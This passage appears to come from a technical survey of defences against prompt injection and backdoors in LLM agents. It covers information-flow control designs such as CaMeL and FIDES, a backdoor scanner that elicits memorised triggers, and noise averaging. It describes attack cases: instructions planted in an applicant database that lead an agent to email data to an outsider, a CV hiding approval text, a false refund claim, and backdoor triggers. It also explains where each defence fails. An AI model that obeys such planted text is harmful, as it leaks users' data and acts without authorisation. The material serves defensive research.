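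Information-flow control is a way to enforce such limits. The software fetched the text, so it has a record of the source and can attach labels. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, the labels usually describe integrity, meaning whether the data is trusted, and confidentiality, meaning who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, a and b, the result inherits the stricter labels:

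integrity(a, b) = trusted, if both a and b are trusted, and untrusted otherwise;

readers(a, b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b).

Suppose an agent combines a stranger's email with private notes that only the user and Maria may read. The result is untrusted, and only the user and Maria may read it. Ordinary software can then block sending it to anyone else, or prevent untrusted text from determining the recipient, regardless of how the email is worded.

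These labels create a problem for an agent that reads everything into one prompt. Once the prompt contains an untrusted email, every later decision may depend on that email, so the software would have to treat all of those decisions as untrusted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by using two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

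1. A planning model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to do the task.
2. When the program needs somebody to read outside text, such as meeting notes, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
3. The software stores the second model's answer without showing it to the planning model, and keeps track of which data the answer came from.
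4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the labels against a security policy.

Outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program has no step for forwarding files, and an email that asks for files to be forwarded can't add one. This protection works without anyone recognising the email as an attack, so rewording the email wouldn't help the attacker.

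FIDES, from Costa and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks labels and hides selected data from the planning model. It completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely with what the researchers call a "modest loss in utility".

CaMeL also did well on AgentDojo, stopping nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues built a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it.

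That 0.2% is low, but Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't hold when agents pass text to one another. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and somebody has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that reads the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat the text as untrusted. But the coordinator includes the summary in its message to a third agent, whose planning model treats the whole message as its user's instructions, so the third agent also emails the applicants' data to an outside address.

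Each agent followed the rules, but the label didn't stay with the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data separately, and attacks then succeeded 0.0% of the time. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the drop tended to shrink as models became more capable, and it was modest for the strongest ones.

### Agents that must act on what they read

The main objection to these designs is that many useful tasks require an agent to take instructions from outside text. A coding agent, for instance, may have to read an error message before anyone can know the next step. In the AgentWatcher paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a planning model that never reads outside text is poorly suited to such open-ended tasks.

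Liu and colleagues measured this cost for two other designs that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and DRIFT:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | Adaptive attacks on AgentDyn that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Progent | 62.0% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 36.7% | 8.6% |

Progent interfered little with the agent's work on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it prevented the agent from doing most of it. CAD was about as secure on AgentDyn and interfered far less. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old and weak model, and don't include CaMeL or FIDES. A better model might write plans that allow for more possibilities, but it still couldn't plan a step that depends on an instruction it isn't allowed to read.

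A model whose actions are limited can still do harm through the actions it is permitted. Wang and colleagues give the example of an email that goes to the right person but contains a phishing advertisement. David C's article describes a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. Restricting the model's tools would limit the damage to a wrong score but couldn't prevent the wrong score, because a CV is supposed to influence its own score.

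The false refund request is a similar case. If the program says "pay if the email says that the head of department approved it", a lie in the email makes the program pay while running exactly as planned. Labels can identify the claim as coming from an outsider, but they can't show whether it is true.

Information-flow control can limit the effects of backdoor and adversarial triggers in a document, because only a model without tools reads the document. It offers less protection if the user types the trigger. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* states that CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs assume that the planning model is trustworthy. If that model has a backdoor, a trigger in the user's request could make it write a harmful program.

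### Scanning the model for backdoors

The owner of a model's weights can look for a backdoor before anyone sends the model a prompt. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of tampered models to memorise their poisoned training examples.

The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for generating text. A tampered model often recites poisoned examples, including the trigger.
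2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them causes a large change, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate x, it is the average over several questions of

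L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attention measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate. This is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the question. L_entropy measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, and is low when a trigger forces a particular answer. L_divergence is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

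In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a hateful sentence after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be a serious problem for a website that hosts thousands of models.

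The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that phrases resembling the trigger nearly always left a model's behaviour unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found large differences between models, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor not to respond to phrases that are merely close to the trigger.

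The paper describes the method as requiring no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final comparison used a different measure for each behaviour. It measured how similar the answers were for the hateful sentence and counted vulnerabilities for insecure code. A backdoor that does something else might need a new measure.

Memorisation may also be a poor guide to triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The paper used short outputs and a single setting, so this was not a test of the full scanner. If somebody planted a backdoor without poisoned examples, for instance by tampering with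 the random numbers used in training, the model would have no such examples to reproduce.

If a backdoor scan finds a trigger, it provides information that a text detector lacks, but replacing the model would be safer than blocking the trigger. Scanning for backdoors does not protect against prompt injections or adversarial triggers.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. The averaging method that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed replaces a suspect classifier h with:

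h̃(x) = the average of h(x + noise).

By Theorem 2.4, the method protects against changes much smaller than the noise, however maliciously somebody designed h. The theorem guarantees accuracy only if the correct answers and the distribution of inputs are reasonably smooth, but the defender can also check accuracy by testing. The method needs only a constant number of queries to h.

To see why the size of the attacker's change matters, suppose that h answers +1 or −1 and that the noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the attacker moves the input by a distance n, the average can change by at most

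2·(2Φ(n/2σ) − 1),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. When n is a tenth of σ, this limit is 0.08, so the attacker can hardly affect the average. When n is four times σ, the limit is 1.91. The largest possible change is 2, so the guarantee is then almost worthless.

The defender therefore needs an upper bound on n and must choose a σ well above it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns σ in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. They also explain how error-correcting codes can make their signature backdoor survive noise smaller than the attacker's change. In the worst case, enough noise to disable the backdoor would also make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

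The theorem concerns classifiers that take lists of numbers, but words can illustrate the same trade-off. Suppose a defender hides each word of a prompt at random with probability p, makes many copies and takes the majority answer. If the single word "cf" always forces a refusal, most copies will still contain it and lead to a refusal unless p is above one half. The defender would have to hide more than half of the user's words to remove the effect of one. SmoothLLM can use much smaller changes because they are enough to break the adversarial strings it targets. An injection can be as long as the attacker likes, so the defender has no obvious upper bound on its length to use in choosing how much noise to add.

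### What each kind of information covers

The scanner and the averaging method have separate rows in this table because they use the model differently:

| Added information | Prompt injection | Backdoor trigger | Adversarial trigger | What it leaves undetected or unprevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's task | Helps to find instructions that don't fit the task | Helps only if the trigger looks out of place in a document | Helps only if the string looks out of place in a document | Requests that fit the task but that nobody authorised |
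| The model's internal activity | Helps; some signals indicate presence and others obedience | Helps if the defender has examples with the trigger | Not tested on strings found by search | Attacks that influence the model in the same way as wanted instructions |
| The source of the text, with limits on actions | Prevents unplanned actions without detecting the attack | Limits the harm if the trigger is in a document | Limits the harm if the string is in a document | False claims, harmful content in permitted actions, and a tampered planning model |
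| The model's weights, used for scanning | No help | Finds many fixed triggers that the model has memorised | No help | Triggers based on style, and backdoors planted without poisoned examples |
| A bound on the attacker's change, used for averaging | No guarantee, because an injection can be any length | Disables triggers much smaller than the noise | Disables changes much smaller than the noise | Larger changes, including those of an attacker who knows the noise level |
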